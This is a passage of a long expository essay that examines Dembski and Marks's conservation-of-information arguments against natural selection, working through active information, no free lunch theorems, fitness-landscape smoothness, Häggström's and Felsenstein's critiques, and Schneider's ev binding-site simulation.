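For 100 guesses this probability is about 0.52, while 100 blind guesses at the whole phrase succeed with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³⁹. The active information is therefore about 126 bits. A more systematic search is faster still. It guesses 28 As, then 28 Bs, and so on. After 26 guesses it has identified every character, since any positions still unidentified must hold the 27th symbol.

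Dawkins's program relies on mutation and selection instead and doesn't lock correct letters in place. Dembski and Marks also analyse a simple mutation search that is closer to it. It flips one random digit in a string of zeros and ones and keeps the change if the string then matches the target better. Take a string of 131 digits, which is almost as hard to guess blindly as the weasel phrase, and start with every digit wrong. When k digits are still wrong, a flip corrects one with probability k/131, so the next improvement takes 131/k flips on average. Adding these waits gives

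131 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/131) ≈ 715 flips

Blind search would need about 2.7 × 10^39 guesses. The mutation search gains 131 bits in 715 queries, or about 0.18 bits per query.

The improvement comes from a score that gives credit for partial success. If each guess were marked only "right" or "wrong" as a whole, no algorithm could improve on non-repeating blind search when every phrase is equally likely to be the target. Dembski and Marks are right that the score matters a great deal, but their measure applies to the algorithm and its score together and doesn't divide the active information between them.

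### A target on a grid

In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) use a four-by-four grid to show what happens when someone chooses between searches at random. One of the 16 squares is the target, so p = 1/16 and the endogenous information is 4 bits. Search A picks at random from the four squares in the right-hand column, and Search B from the twelve squares in the bottom three rows. A coin toss decides which search to use.

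If the target is in the lower right corner, both searches can find it. A succeeds with probability 1/4 and B with probability 1/12, so

q = ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1/12 = 1/6

The active information is log₂(16/6), or about 1.41 bits. If the target is in the lower left corner instead, A can't find it, q falls to 1/24, and the active information is −0.59 bits. The searches and the coin are the same as before, so the active information depends on the match between the search and the target.

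Dembski and Marks's horizontal no free lunch theorem concerns the average over possible targets. Suppose a set of non-overlapping targets covers the whole search space. The baseline search finds target i with probability ψᵢ and the other search finds it with probability φᵢ. Weighting each target by ψᵢ, the average active information is

Σ ψᵢ log₂(φᵢ/ψᵢ)

This is minus the Kullback–Leibler distance between the two searches, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The distance is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same, so average active information can never be positive. This follows because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Here the average of φᵢ/ψᵢ is the sum of the φᵢ, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

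Dembski and Marks interpret the theorem to mean that an uninformed assisted search will do worse than the baseline on average. This is true of active information, which is a logarithm, but not of the chance of success. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a search opens the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. Its active information is 0.58 bits if the prize is in the first box and −1 bit if it is in the second, which averages −0.21 bits. Yet its average chance of finding the prize is (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2, the same as for blind search. The grid is a more extreme case. Three squares in the top row lie outside both A and B, so the average active information over all 16 squares is minus infinity, while the average chance of success is exactly 1/16.

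### Choosing a search at random

The displacement argument depends on a theorem about the search for a search, which is meant to measure how hard it is to find a good search by drawing one at random from a collection. The collection could be a set of computer programs, and an AI system that designs AI systems also fits the description of a search for a search. But the theorem leaves out how a search works and represents it only by the probabilities with which it ends at each point. Felsenstein and English (2015) explain in *Fitness surfaces and searches* that two processes with the same probabilities therefore count as one search, and that a process counts as a search even if it ignores fitness or moves toward lower fitness.

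For 16 points, a search is therefore a list of 16 probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose someone draws such a list uniformly at random. The draw treats all the points alike, so each point has an average probability of 1/16, and a target of k points has an average probability of k/16. On average, then, a randomly drawn search succeeds with probability p, the same as blind search. Dembski and Marks call this conservation of uniformity.

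The rest follows from Markov's inequality, a basic result about averages. Suppose a share s of the searches succeed with probability q or better. Those searches alone contribute at least s × q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. Since the average is p, s × q is at most p, and so

s ≤ p/q

Taking logarithms gives the bound in bits. The difficulty of drawing a search at least this good is −log₂ s, which is at least log₂(q/p), the active information of a search that succeeds with probability exactly q. In this sense, finding a better search takes at least as much information as the better search provides. The mathematics isn't controversial, and Felsenstein and English say they won't argue with the details.

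For a single target among 16 points and q = 1/2, the bound is (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8, or 3 bits. The exact share of searches that end at the target at least half the time is much smaller. With three points, for example, all the possible searches form a triangle. Each corner is a search that always ends at one particular point, and blind search is in the centre. The searches that end at the target at least half the time fill a smaller triangle in one corner. Its sides are half as long, so it has a quarter of the area, while the bound allows two thirds. With 16 points the shape has 15 dimensions, and halving its size in each of them leaves (1/2)^15 of the volume, which is 1 in 32,768, or 15 bits.

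For one target among K points, the exact share of searches that succeed with probability at least q is (1 − q)^(K−1). Dembski and Marks build their strict vertical no free lunch theorem on this formula. When q is small, finding such a search takes about q/p natural units of information (1.44 bits each), whereas the active information is the logarithm of q/p. Each extra bit of active information therefore roughly doubles the information needed to find the search. A second version of the theorem gives a more complicated bound for larger targets.

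An earlier conference paper by Dembski and Marks described the space of all search algorithms as finite. In a blog post, *Blunder in the new Dembski-Marks paper*, English points out that the space is infinite if algorithms can make random choices, because the probability of each choice can take infinitely many values. *The Search for a Search* works with a continuous space of probabilities, so the mistake doesn't affect its theorem. English also notes that hardly any of the possible lists of probabilities correspond to a computer program, let alone one short and fast enough to use.

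For the weasel phrase, K is about 1.2 × 10^40, so by the exact formula, drawing a search that finds the phrase half the time would require about 1.2 × 10^40 bits. The p/q bound gives only 132 bits. Yet 133 bits are enough to write the phrase down, and a search that prints it succeeds every time. The exact formula gives such a huge figure because it assumes that the search is drawn uniformly from all possible lists of probabilities. Other collections of searches have the same average success but require very different numbers of bits, as this comparison for one target among 16 points shows.

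| Collection of searches | Average success | Share that succeed at least half the time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return one fixed point (16 searches) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Toss a coin between two fixed points (120 searches) | 1/16 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| All lists of probabilities, drawn uniformly | 1/16 | 1/32,768 | 15 bits |

The coin-tossing searches reach the bound exactly. Of the 120 pairs of points, 15, or 1/8, include the target, and each of those searches finds it half the time. No collection with an average success of 1/16 can have a larger share of searches that succeed at least half the time. The p/q bound is therefore the more general result, and the exponential difficulty is specific to one particular collection.

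The bound also fails if the average is higher than p. On the grid, a coin toss between A and B has an average success of 1/6 when the target is in the lower right corner. Half the tosses select A, which succeeds with probability 1/4, but under the bound p/q, at most a quarter of them could select a search that good. Dembski and Marks respond that the choice between A and B already contains 1.41 bits of active information, which passes down to the search. One can then ask where that choice came from and apply the theorem to a collection of such choices. At every level, the bound holds only if the average success is no more than p.

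### Fixing the algorithm and varying the problem

The same bound applies if the algorithm stays fixed and the problems vary. *The Famine of Forte* (Montañez 2016) describes a problem as a target together with an information resource, such as a fitness function or a set of training data. The collection of problems pairs every target of a given size with every resource. With a given resource, an algorithm behaves the same way whatever the target is, so its average success over the targets is p. (Montañez averages the chance of success over the queries in a run.) The algorithm can therefore achieve success q or better on at most a fraction p/q of the problems. Equivalently, it can have an advantage of b bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of them.

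Montañez draws a consequence for fitness functions. If the algorithm and fitness function are fixed and the search makes a single query, at most two points in the search space can each have a probability of 1/2 or more of being returned, because the probabilities add up to 1. So if the target is a single point placed without regard to the fitness function, at most two of its possible locations would let the search find it at least half the time, however large the space is.

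Unlike the no free lunch theorem, this result doesn't assume that every problem is equally likely to arise, and Montañez presents it as an answer to critics of that assumption. Favourable problems are few, whatever their probabilities. But a small number of problems can have most of the probability, and Montañez accepts that an algorithm will do well on average if most of the problems it is given are favourable. So the theorem doesn't show how often an algorithm will be given a favourable problem.

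Another of Montañez's theorems deals with resources that are related to the target. Let I(T;F) be the mutual information between the target T and the resource F. If all targets of the given size are equally likely, the average success is at most

(I(T;F) + 1) / (−log₂ p)

An extra term raises the limit when some targets are more likely than others. Suppose a program has to learn a yes-or-no rule for 100 cases, and success means getting fewer than ten of them wrong. Of the 2^100 possible rules, about 2^41 are that close to the correct one, so a blind guess has about a 1 in 2^59 chance of success, which is a difficulty of 59 bits. If the training data share 20 bits of mutual information with the target, the program can succeed at most 21/59 of the time, or about 36%. With 58 bits or more, the bound allows the program to succeed every time, though a poor program may still use the data badly.

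This theorem doesn't require a person to supply the mutual information or to know that it exists. Often the target is the set of points whose fitness is above some threshold, so the target and the fitness function are related by definition.

### An identity and its baseline

For any blind search that succeeds with probability p and any other search that succeeds with probability q,

−log₂ p = −log₂ q + log₂(q/p)

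By definition, the endogenous information always equals the exogenous information plus the active information. Dembski's 2006 paper compares information to money, which "obeys strict accounting principles". The comparison works for this equation, in which a gain in one entry has to match a loss in another. But the equation doesn't identify where the information came from, since it holds whether the second search succeeded by luck, by design or through the effects of physical laws.

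The entries also depend on the baseline. *Conservation of Information in Search* acknowledges this when it remarks that "other baselines can be used". Suppose the lock's manufacturer makes only locks with even digits, and a thief always guesses even digits. Measured against all 100,000 combinations, the thief's search has 5 bits of active information. Measured against the 3,125 combinations that the manufacturer uses, it has none. The lock opens equally often in either case. Moving from a baseline of p to a baseline of r transfers log₂(r/p) bits from the active information to the starting point:

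log₂(q/p) = log₂(q/r) + log₂(r/p)

The p/q bound goes further than the identity because it limits how many good searches a collection can contain. If a search is drawn at random from a collection whose average success is p, the chance of getting one with success q or better is at most p/q. The proof doesn't show that any such draw took place, or that a particular collection is the right one to use. The bound's relevance to evolution depends on whether a uniform draw is a reasonable model of how organisms come to have the fitness landscapes they do.

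## Do the search theorems show that evolution needs a designed landscape?

Dembski applies the displacement argument to fitness landscapes. If natural selection reaches complex adaptations because the landscape slopes in a helpful direction, he asks why it slopes that way. His critics agree that selection needs a suitable landscape but dispute that such a landscape is improbable. Dembski concludes that it is improbable by treating every conceivable landscape, or every conceivable search, as equally likely.

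### Explaining the factory as well as the car

Dembski and Marks allow that common descent and natural selection may both be correct, and their argument is strongest when it grants this. In *The Displacement Fallacy*, an advance section of his monograph *The Law of Conservation of Information*, Dembski (2025) compares a Tesla car with the factory that builds it. Learning that a car came off an automated production line doesn't remove the need for a designer, because somebody designed the line. In the same way, he argues, if selection makes eyes and wings probable, whatever allows selection to do so needs an explanation too.

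In Evolution News & Views in 2012, he supported this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the rule that circumstances common to two cases can't explain why their outcomes differ. The biologist Kenneth Miller had written that selection, replication and mutation are enough to increase biological information. Dembski replied that many computer simulations have all three and make no progress, while others solve hard engineering problems, so something else must explain the difference. He thinks it is the fitness function. He mentions a Boeing engineer who called himself a "penalty-function artist" because most penalty functions (fitness functions that are minimized rather than maximized) were useless and finding one that worked took skill. This much is sound, and Häggström, one of Dembski's harshest critics, also says that hill-climbing works only because of how fitness is arranged.

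Dawkins compared a complex adaptation to the summit of a mountain, Mount Improbable, which nobody could reach in one leap but which has a long, gentle path up it. Dembski objects first that the mountain might be sheer on every side, in which case selection couldn't climb it. He also objects that even if there is a path, most ways a mountain could form might not leave one, so a climbable mountain would itself be improbable. Only the first objection is about whether evolution happened by natural selection, since the second would apply even if biologists had traced every step.

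To put a number on the second objection, Dembski uses a die. The target is item 6, so one roll succeeds with probability 1/6. Now suppose a machine tosses a coin and delivers item 6 if it lands heads and one of the other five items, chosen at random, if it lands tails. This machine succeeds half the time, but there are six possible machines of this kind, one favouring each item. Dembski gives each a probability of 1/6, because nothing except a label distinguishes them. The probability of getting the right machine and then getting item 6 from it is

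1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12

which is worse than rolling the die. (He leaves out the other five machines, each of which delivers item 6 a tenth of the time. They contribute another 1/12, so choosing a machine at random and running it succeeds with probability 1/6, exactly like the die.) The treasure maps work the same way.

If something made the right machine likely, one can then ask what made that thing likely, and so on back. Dembski concludes that without input from an intelligence, the information now in living things must have existed in some form since the Big Bang. According to *Irreducible Intelligence*, an ID the Future podcast episode about the monograph, he allows only three ultimate sources of information: frontloading (the information was there from the start), brute chance, and what he calls irreducible intelligence. He chooses the last, by which he appears to mean a mind that creates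 information and isn't itself the product of blind matter.

### The offloading inequality

Dembski (2026), in *The Universe Doesn’t Do Charity*, renames displacement "offloading" and bases it on an inequality from elementary probability. For any two events E and F,

P(F) × P(E | F) ≤ P(E)

In Dembski's first example, E is that it's wet outside and F is that it's raining. Rain always makes it wet, so P(E | F) is 1, and rain can't be more probable than wetness. It may be less probable, because a sprinkler could also make it wet. Dembski then takes E to be something very improbable, such as a monkey typing Shakespeare, and F to be whatever made it likely, and concludes that F must be improbable too.

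The inequality is true, but its P(E) is the overall probability of E, counting every way E could happen, including through F. If it rains on 40% of days, it is wet on at least 40% of days. Dembski's figure of 1 in 10^40 for the weasel phrase is its probability under blind search, not its overall probability. The overall probability that the phrase would appear on Dawkins's screen was high because he had decided to write a program that produced it.

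The inequality can fail if the blind-search probability replaces P(E). The probability that water molecules scattered at random through the atmosphere would all end up on the same street is minuscule, but that doesn't mean rain is rare. To use the inequality against natural selection, Dembski would need the probability of an adaptation in the world as it is, including the effects of selection, which is the probability in dispute.

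The inequality also holds when F is the act of a designer, as it is in several of Dembski's examples. In one, an insider gives a safecracker the combination. In another, someone engineers the ocean currents so that a bottle reaches one particular person. Dembski also discusses a 2001 television debate in which Eugenie Scott, a defender of evolution, compared natural selection to a technician who whites out a monkey's typing mistakes. He asks where anyone would find a technician who knows Shakespeare well enough to do this. The question is fair, but it applies to designers too. If E has a tiny overall probability, then so does "a designer made sure of E". Dembski exempts intelligence by treating the ability to create information as its defining property, an extra premise that he doesn't derive from the inequality.

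### One changed letter

In *No Free Lunch*, Dembski took his baseline from Wolpert and Macready's theorem. According to Häggström, the argument is that either the real landscape looks like a random draw from all possible ones, in which case selection can do no better than blind search, or an intelligent designer must have shaped it.

Häggström first shows that the real fitness landscape looks nothing like a random one. On a random landscape, the fitness values of neighbouring genotypes are independent, so changing one letter of a human genome would be as bad as assembling all three billion letters at random. Häggström estimates that the odds against a random genome producing anything like a large animal are at least 10^1000 to 1. People are born with new mutations, and on such a landscape practically every one would be fatal. In reality, most single-letter changes to human DNA have no detectable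 effect on fitness. The 2025 post on The Panda's Thumb equates the damage from one mutation on a random landscape with that from changing about 2.25 billion letters at once, since a random genome would match a given human genome at about a quarter of its positions by chance.

Häggström finds the other conclusion, that a landscape unlike a random draw must be designed, so silly that it is embarrassing to refute. Uniform distributions have no special status as descriptions of what the laws of nature produce, and they are seldom good models of physical or biological systems. Similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout science, and Häggström sees the tendency of similar genomes to have similar fitness, which he calls clustering, as an example. Wein had said much the same in 2002, and Dembski dismissed it as "bogus".

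A defender might answer that the theorem's average includes smooth landscapes, and that someone who doesn't know which landscape is real should weight them all equally. Häggström replies with a thought experiment. Suppose biologists measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genotypes, each pair very different from the rest. The two values within each pair are almost the same, but values vary widely between pairs. Anyone would expect the next pair to match as well. But under equal weighting, the unmeasured values are still independent of one another, so 1,000 matching pairs give no reason to expect another. Someone who weights all landscapes equally to reflect ignorance is therefore committed to ignoring any evidence of smoothness.

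Wolpert criticised Dembski's use of the theorem in a 2002 review, *William Dembski's Treatment of the No Free Lunch Theorems Is Written in Jello*. Häggström thinks the review is probably the origin of the biologist H. Allen Orr's later objection that the theorem doesn't apply to species that evolve together. When a predator becomes faster, the fitness of every genotype in its prey may change. English had made a related point in 1996. Häggström accepts that no published theorem covered this case but thinks one would be easy to devise. Fitness would be a function of a genotype and of which other genotypes exist, and every such function would get equal weight. Dembski could therefore probably fill the gap that the objection shows in his argument, but he would still be averaging over landscapes on which a single mutation is as harmful as replacing the whole genome.

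### A climber on a thousand bases

Felsenstein first read Dembski and Marks's theorem about choosing a search as a claim about landscapes, and he and English correct this in their 2015 post. They think the correction weakens the design argument further, because most of the searches the theorem covers ignore fitness. They imagine a very simple organism to show how unusual a search becomes as soon as it responds to fitness.

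The organism has a sequence of 1,000 DNA bases. Each base could change to any of three others, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ by one base. The organism starts at a random sequence, and in each generation it moves to its fittest neighbour, or stays where it is if it is already fitter than all of them. Felsenstein and English take the target to be the single fittest sequence. Let p be the probability that one random draw hits the target. The organism reaches the target within one move with probability 3,001p, because it succeeds if it starts there or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours. This is true on every landscape where no two sequences are equally fit, however rough the landscape is.

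English also ran simulations on random landscapes, where the climber soon gets stuck. Felsenstein writes in *Dembski's Argument in Chicago* (The Panda's Thumb, 2014) that such a landscape has a vast number of very sharp peaks, and that evolution stalls once it has climbed the nearest one. Even so, the peaks where the climber stopped in English's simulations were typically higher than 99.98% of all sequences.

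These results are a fair reply to the theorem, which compares a search with a single random draw and ignores how much work the search does. They are much weaker evidence that selection achieves anything on a random landscape. The climber compares 3,001 sequences in one move, and 3,001 blind draws would find the target just as often. English had made the same complaint about Dembski and Marks, who counted repeated guesses as information. Similarly, the best of about 5,000 random draws would typically rank above 99.98% of sequences. The remaining 0.02% still contains more than 10^598 sequences. If working sequences are as rare as Dembski believes, hardly any of the peaks on a random landscape would be working sequences.

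Smoothness makes far more difference. In the most favourable case, the landscape has no local peaks and each move corrects one base. With 49 moves, the climber reaches the target from any sequence that differs from it at 49 positions or fewer. Felsenstein and English count about 1.2 × 10^107 such sequences, which gives about 356 bits of active information in Dembski and Marks's units. The climber compares roughly 147,000 sequences, and the same number of blind draws would give only 17 bits. With 1,000 moves, it reaches the target from any sequence, which gives the full 2,000 bits. Felsenstein and English write that some of the active information, and quite possibly all of it, is present once genotypes differ in fitness and ordinary physics determines what they produce. By these figures, nearly all of it has to come from the physics.

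### Earwax and kidneys

Dembski complained in 2012 that crediting "the environment" with supplying information explains no more than crediting the interstate highways with Walmart's success. He asked what it is about the environment that supplies the information. Felsenstein and English answer that most long-range interactions in the physical world are weak. The 2025 post on The Panda's Thumb gives the example that the floor doesn't collapse when someone across the room waves a hand. Similarly, genes that affect earwax and genes that affect the kidneys act in different places, and often at different times, so a change in one usually has little influence on the effect of a change in the other.

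On a random landscape, everything interacts with everything else. Even if two mutations are each known to be mild, the fitness of an organism with both is a fresh random draw. In real organisms, two harmful mutations are usually worse than one, and two helpful ones are usually better. This regularity allows selection to build on earlier gains. The argument from distance is less persuasive within a single protein, where the parts are packed together and affect each other strongly. It therefore supports some smoothness but doesn't establish how much there is in any particular case.

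A commenter in Roy's Peaceful Science thread *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2* describes the monograph's reply to the argument from physics, which the commenter had made at The Panda's Thumb ten years earlier. The commenter reports that Dembski treats the argument as a claim that all fitness landscapes are smooth, then gives examples of physical processes that aren't. The commenter calls this a straw man, because the argument only requires many landscapes to be much smoother than a random one. If the report is accurate, the complaint is justified, since a landscape can have cliffs and still be very different from a random one.

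This exchange doesn't refute Dembski's first objection, that Mount Improbable might be sheer. Häggström says that clustering doesn't guarantee that selection can reach the highest peaks. Whether it can reach a particular peak is a question about biology, and Dembski relies on the biochemist Michael Behe to answer it. Behe points out that a mousetrap made of five parts catches no mice if any part is missing. Some biological systems seem to be like this, and it is hard to see what selection could favour before the last part is in place. Häggström answers that Behe neglects parts that first evolved for another purpose and parts that began as spare copies of existing genes.

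An example in the thread shows how hard it is to prove that no path exists. A passage quoted there describes a computer search of a standard word list that found no evolutionary path from A to HYMN, ENVY, TOFU, OBEY or IDOL. A commenter then reached TOFU through A, O, OF, OFF and TOFF, which was evidently not on the list. The commenter reached ENVY by joining two words already reached, EN and JOY, to make ENJOY, which leads to ENVOY and then ENVY. Whether a word can be reached depends on which other words count as viable and which changes the rules allow. Evolution can duplicate and recombine genes as well as make changes like replacing a single letter, and nobody has a complete list of the sequences that work.

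Whether selection can reach a target depends on whether there are fitter sequences next to the ones already reached, not on how rare the target is. In the ID the Future episode, the interviewer cites an estimate by the biologist Douglas Axe that only one sequence in 10^77 forms a functional protein fold, and asks how the law turns this rarity into something evolution can't overcome. But on the smooth landscape for 1,000 bases, the fittest sequence is one in 10^602, and the climber always finds it.

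*RNA Sequence-to-Structure Mapping Has Limited Evolutionary Benefit*, by Ewert and Axe, deals with the folding of RNA, a relative of DNA whose sequence determines its shape. Its abstract, as quoted in another Peaceful Science thread, *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, maintains that the challenge to unguided evolution "remains unanswered". The thread mostly makes fun of the paper, but the paper's question is better than the ones about all possible landscapes, because researchers can measure how RNA shapes change with sequence. The 2025 post at The Panda's Thumb adds that landscapes needn't be equally smooth everywhere, and that in computer simulations evolving populations have moved into regions where improvement is easier. It also argues that landscapes must be smooth enough for evolution because people did evolve, though it concedes that this won't persuade anyone who doubts that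 selection had much to do with it.

### Uniform over what?

Häggström's objection to uniform distributions applies to random searches as well as to random landscapes. "Equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone decides what to count. For one target among 16 points, if every list of 16 probabilities is equally likely, only 1 search in 32,768 has at least a 50% chance of finding the target. But if one instead describes each search by its chance of finding the target, and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, half of the searches do. Both descriptions cover the same range of chances but weight them differently.

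For example, suppose one of Dembski's machines has a dial that sets the probability of delivering item 6 anywhere from 0 to 1, with the other five items sharing the rest equally. If someone spins the dial at random, half the settings make the machine at least as good as the coin-tossing one, and the average chance of success is 1/2. The p/q bound doesn't apply, because it assumes an average of 1/6.

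Dembski could fairly reply that the dial was built around item 6. He assigned equal probabilities to his six machines because they differed only in their labels, and any collection that treats all the items alike has an average success of 1/6. Treating items alike is sensible for dice and treasure maps, but genotypes differ in more than their labels. One might code for an enzyme that digests the available food while another codes for nothing, and this difference affects which gets copied.

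A method of drawing landscapes at random can treat every genotype alike without making smooth landscapes rare. Here are two methods for sequences of 1,000 bases.

- Draw a separate fitness value for each of the 4^1000 sequences. A sequence is a peak if it is fitter than its 3,000 neighbours, which has a probability of 1 in 3,001, so there are about 4 × 10^598 peaks on average.
- Draw a separate contribution for each of the four possible bases at each of the 1,000 positions, which takes only 4,000 numbers, and add up the contributions in each sequence. Barring ties, there is exactly one peak, and a climber reaches it from any starting point.

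Both methods can draw their numbers uniformly from the same range, and neither favours any sequence over another. Adding up contributions isn't a realistic model of an organism, since genes interact, but it is as uniform as drawing a fitness for every sequence, and it produces only smooth landscapes.

This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern targets chosen without regard to the landscape. When the contributions are random, the fittest sequence is equally likely to be any of the 4^1000 sequences. A climber always reaches it, but has only a 1 in 4^1000 chance of reaching a sequence that somebody named in advance, as the theorems imply.

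The weasel program had to arrive at a phrase chosen in advance. Dembski is right that Dawkins picked the fitness function for this purpose and that an equally good one exists for any other string of 28 characters. Dawkins had made the same point himself in a 2000 email to Dembski, citing a page of *The Blind Watchmaker* where he warns readers not to take the distant target literally. He added that in real life the criterion is survival. Evolution doesn't have to reach a genotype that someone specified beforehand. Felsenstein and English add that a species can do well without finding the best genotype, since whether it dies out depends on how fit it is along the way.

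Dembski finds "survival" a ludicrously inadequate answer, and he has a point, because bacteria survive very well without eyes or brains. For evolution to produce complex organisms, the landscape must also have paths on which greater complexity brings greater fitness. He quotes the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who isn't a design advocate, asking where such well-suited landscapes came from and answering, "No one knows." Kauffman's question deserves an answer, but it concerns how organisms and their surroundings work, and averaging over every conceivable landscape doesn't help answer it.

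### Why physics is as it is

If physics makes fitness landscapes smooth, a defender of the displacement argument can ask why physics is like that. The blog post *Intelligent Designs 2001 Space Odyssey* (2015) agrees with Felsenstein that the laws of physics smooth fitness landscapes. It also agrees with Dembski that if all possible searches are equally probable beforehand, the one our universe carries out must be very special.

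Dembski had already extended his argument this way in 2012, in Evolution News & Views. He suggested viewing the universe as the solution to the search problem of making life possible, since its laws and constants would have to take very precise values. Felsenstein and English reply that this is an argument to have with cosmologists. Biologists want to know how populations behave under the actual laws of physics, and under those laws landscapes tend to be smooth.

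That reply changes what the law of conservation of information is about, though it doesn't refute the cosmological argument. If the design is in the laws of physics, natural selection could have produced every adaptation on Earth without further help. A commenter in Roy's thread who has written evolutionary simulations describes the argument as closer to fine-tuning, the claim that the physical constants are suspiciously well suited to life, than to a case against evolution. In a 2022 article, Dembski wrote that selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information", which a biologist could accept.

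In Dembski's scheme, regular laws that make fitness landscapes smooth would presumably count as frontloading. But that term only means that the laws were there from the start, unless there is a further reason to think that someone put them there. His reason is that such laws are improbable, which requires a probability distribution over possible laws of physics. Biologists can check a model of fitness landscapes against thousands of measured mutations, which is how they know that a random landscape is a bad model. Nobody has a sample of universes to check a distribution over laws against, so the claim that such laws are improbable depends entirely on the decision to weight the possibilities equally.

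## Can natural selection move information from the environment into a genome?

Proving that someone designed the laws of physics would not settle what natural selection does under those laws. Most biologists who think in terms of information say that selection carries information about the environment into genomes. Mutation and recombination produce variants regardless of what the environment favours. The environment then affects which variants leave more offspring. Those offspring inherit their parents' genes, so each generation's genes partly reflect what happened to earlier generations.

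### Mice on dark or pale ground

Suppose mice colonise a valley whose ground is equally likely to be dark or pale. Half the mice have an allele (a version of a gene) for dark fur, and half have one for pale fur. Owls catch more of the mice that stand out, so mice that match the ground leave twice as many offspring.

Let E be the colour of the ground and G the allele of a mouse picked at random. Before selection, G is dark half the time whatever the ground is like. The mouse reveals nothing about the valley, and the mutual information I(G;E) is zero. One generation later, two thirds of the mice match the ground. Over all the valleys the mice might have colonised, the uncertainty about G is still 1 bit, but for someone who knows the colour of the ground it has dropped to about 0.918 bits. So

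I(G;E) = H(G) − H(G | E) ≈ 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits

After two generations, four fifths of the mice match and the figure is 0.28 bits. After ten generations, it is 0.99 bits. It can never exceed 1 bit, because the ground's colour has only 1 bit of uncertainty. Mutation on its own adds no information, since dark mutants are no more common on dark ground than on pale. But if all the first mice had been dark, selection could not have favoured pale mice until a mutation produced one. The same calculation would apply to a computer program that learned from rewards.

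This definition works only if the ground could have been either colour. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) avoids that requirement by measuring the Kullback–Leibler distance between a population under selection and the same population evolving without selection. For the mice, this also gives 0.082 bits after one generation.

Other researchers have used different mathematics for the same process. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, argues that the right measure is Fisher information, which describes how much observations reveal about an unknown quantity. Ogbunugafor, Mian and colleagues (2022) interpret the Moran model, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, as an algorithm for learning which genotype is superior. They also design a learning algorithm by treating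 the environment and the population as the two ends of a communication channel, and compare the efficiency of the two algorithms.

### Sixteen binding sites

The two sides have argued most about ev, a simulation by Thomas Schneider of the US National Cancer Institute. It models binding sites, short stretches of DNA where a protein must attach to control genes. Each of its 64 organisms starts with a random genome of 256 bases. Part of the genome encodes a recogniser that stands in for the protein. The recogniser moves along the genome, adds up a weight for each of six consecutive bases, and reports a binding site wherever the total exceeds a threshold. The weights and threshold are stored in the genome, so mutations can change the recogniser as well as the sites.

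At the start of a run, the program picks 16 positions where the protein should bind. An organism makes a mistake if its recogniser misses one of these or identifies a site anywhere else. In each generation, copies of the 32 organisms with the fewest mistakes replace the other 32, and every organism gets one random mutation.

Schneider measures the information in the sites by how similar they are. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, if all 16 sites have the same base at some point in the pattern, that point contributes 2 bits. If two bases are equally common there, it contributes 1 bit, and if all four are, it contributes nothing. Picking out 16 positions from 256 takes log₂(256/16) = 4 bits per site, and Schneider predicted that the sites would evolve to contain about that much information.

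In the published run, the sites started with about 0 bits of information. After 704 generations, an organism made no mistakes, and the information then fluctuated around 4 bits per site. When Schneider turned selection off, the information fell back to zero, halving every 61 generations.

Dembski accused Schneider of claiming to have generated complex specified information for free. Schneider (2001) replied that it was far from free, since 32 organisms had died in each of 704 generations. He divided the total of 22,528 deaths by the 4 bits at a single site to get 5,632 deaths per bit. But the population gained 64 bits over all 16 sites, which works out to 352 deaths per bit.

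The match between the predicted 4 bits and the measured 4 bits is less certain than the rise from zero. *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* points out that ev treats binding as all or nothing, whereas real proteins bind some sites more strongly than others. It also reports results that contradict the predicted equality. Real binding sites may therefore evolve to contain a different amount of information than predicted.

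The positions of the sites give a more direct example of mutual information. The program picks them without reference to the organisms' random genomes, so at first a genome reveals nothing about them. By the end, anyone could run the recogniser of an error-free organism along its genome and read off all 16. If every choice of 16 positions from the 131 available were equally likely, that would be about 67 bits of information about something outside the organism. (It would be less if the sites had to be kept apart.)

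### Who counts the mistakes?

Dembski's main objection is that Schneider smuggled the information in by programming the count of mistakes. Schneider answers that the count stands for something that happens in nature. If a mutation ruins the binding site for a gene that a bacterium needs to digest some sugar, the bacterium does fine until that sugar is its only food, and then it starves. Dembski also suspected fine-tuning in a special rule that stops organisms with equal numbers of mistakes from replacing each other. Schneider removed the rule, and the information rose as before.

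The fuller reply from the design side is *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism* (2010), by Montañez, Ewert and colleagues, including Dembski and Marks. They identify five sources of active information in ev. One is the count of mistakes, which they compare to a child's game of "warmer" and "colder". Three others are the number of tries, the practice of keeping good mutations and discarding bad ones, and a mutation rate within the range that works.

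The remaining source is the recogniser, which tends to find either very few sites or sites nearly everywhere. It finds no sites in about 0.15% of random genomes, while 256 coin tosses would all come up tails about once in 10^77 attempts. The correct answer in ev, 16 sites and 240 non-sites, is therefore the kind the recogniser tends to give. Montañez and colleagues also ran ev with a coin toss deciding whether each position in the second half of the genome was a site. The share of runs that succeeded within 100,000 evaluations fell from 91% to 5%.

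This bias is real, and it makes ev's problem much easier than it looks. But the bias alone doesn't explain ev's success. By the team's own estimate, the chance that a random genome gets the 16 positions right could still be as low as 1 in 2^90, or about 1 in 10^27. Only selection on the count of mistakes gets from there to an error-free organism in tens of thousands of evaluations.

Montañez and colleagues conclude that ev's success isn't due to its evolutionary algorithm, because a simpler search does better. The simpler search has one genome, changes one base at random, and keeps the change unless it increases the number of mistakes. It needed 10,601 evaluations on average, compared with 63,568 for ev's method. (They describe it as roughly 700 times more efficient, but these averages differ by a factor of six.) But the comparison doesn't support their conclusion, because the simpler search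 is also random mutation followed by selection, with a population of one. It shows that ev uses the count of mistakes inefficiently, and Schneider had already called evolution a rather inefficient way of generating information.

Schneider replied that "A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism" examined the wrong quantity. Its "external knowledge" is the information needed to locate the sites, which is outside the genome from the start. The paper never calculated the information in the sites themselves, which starts at zero and rises.

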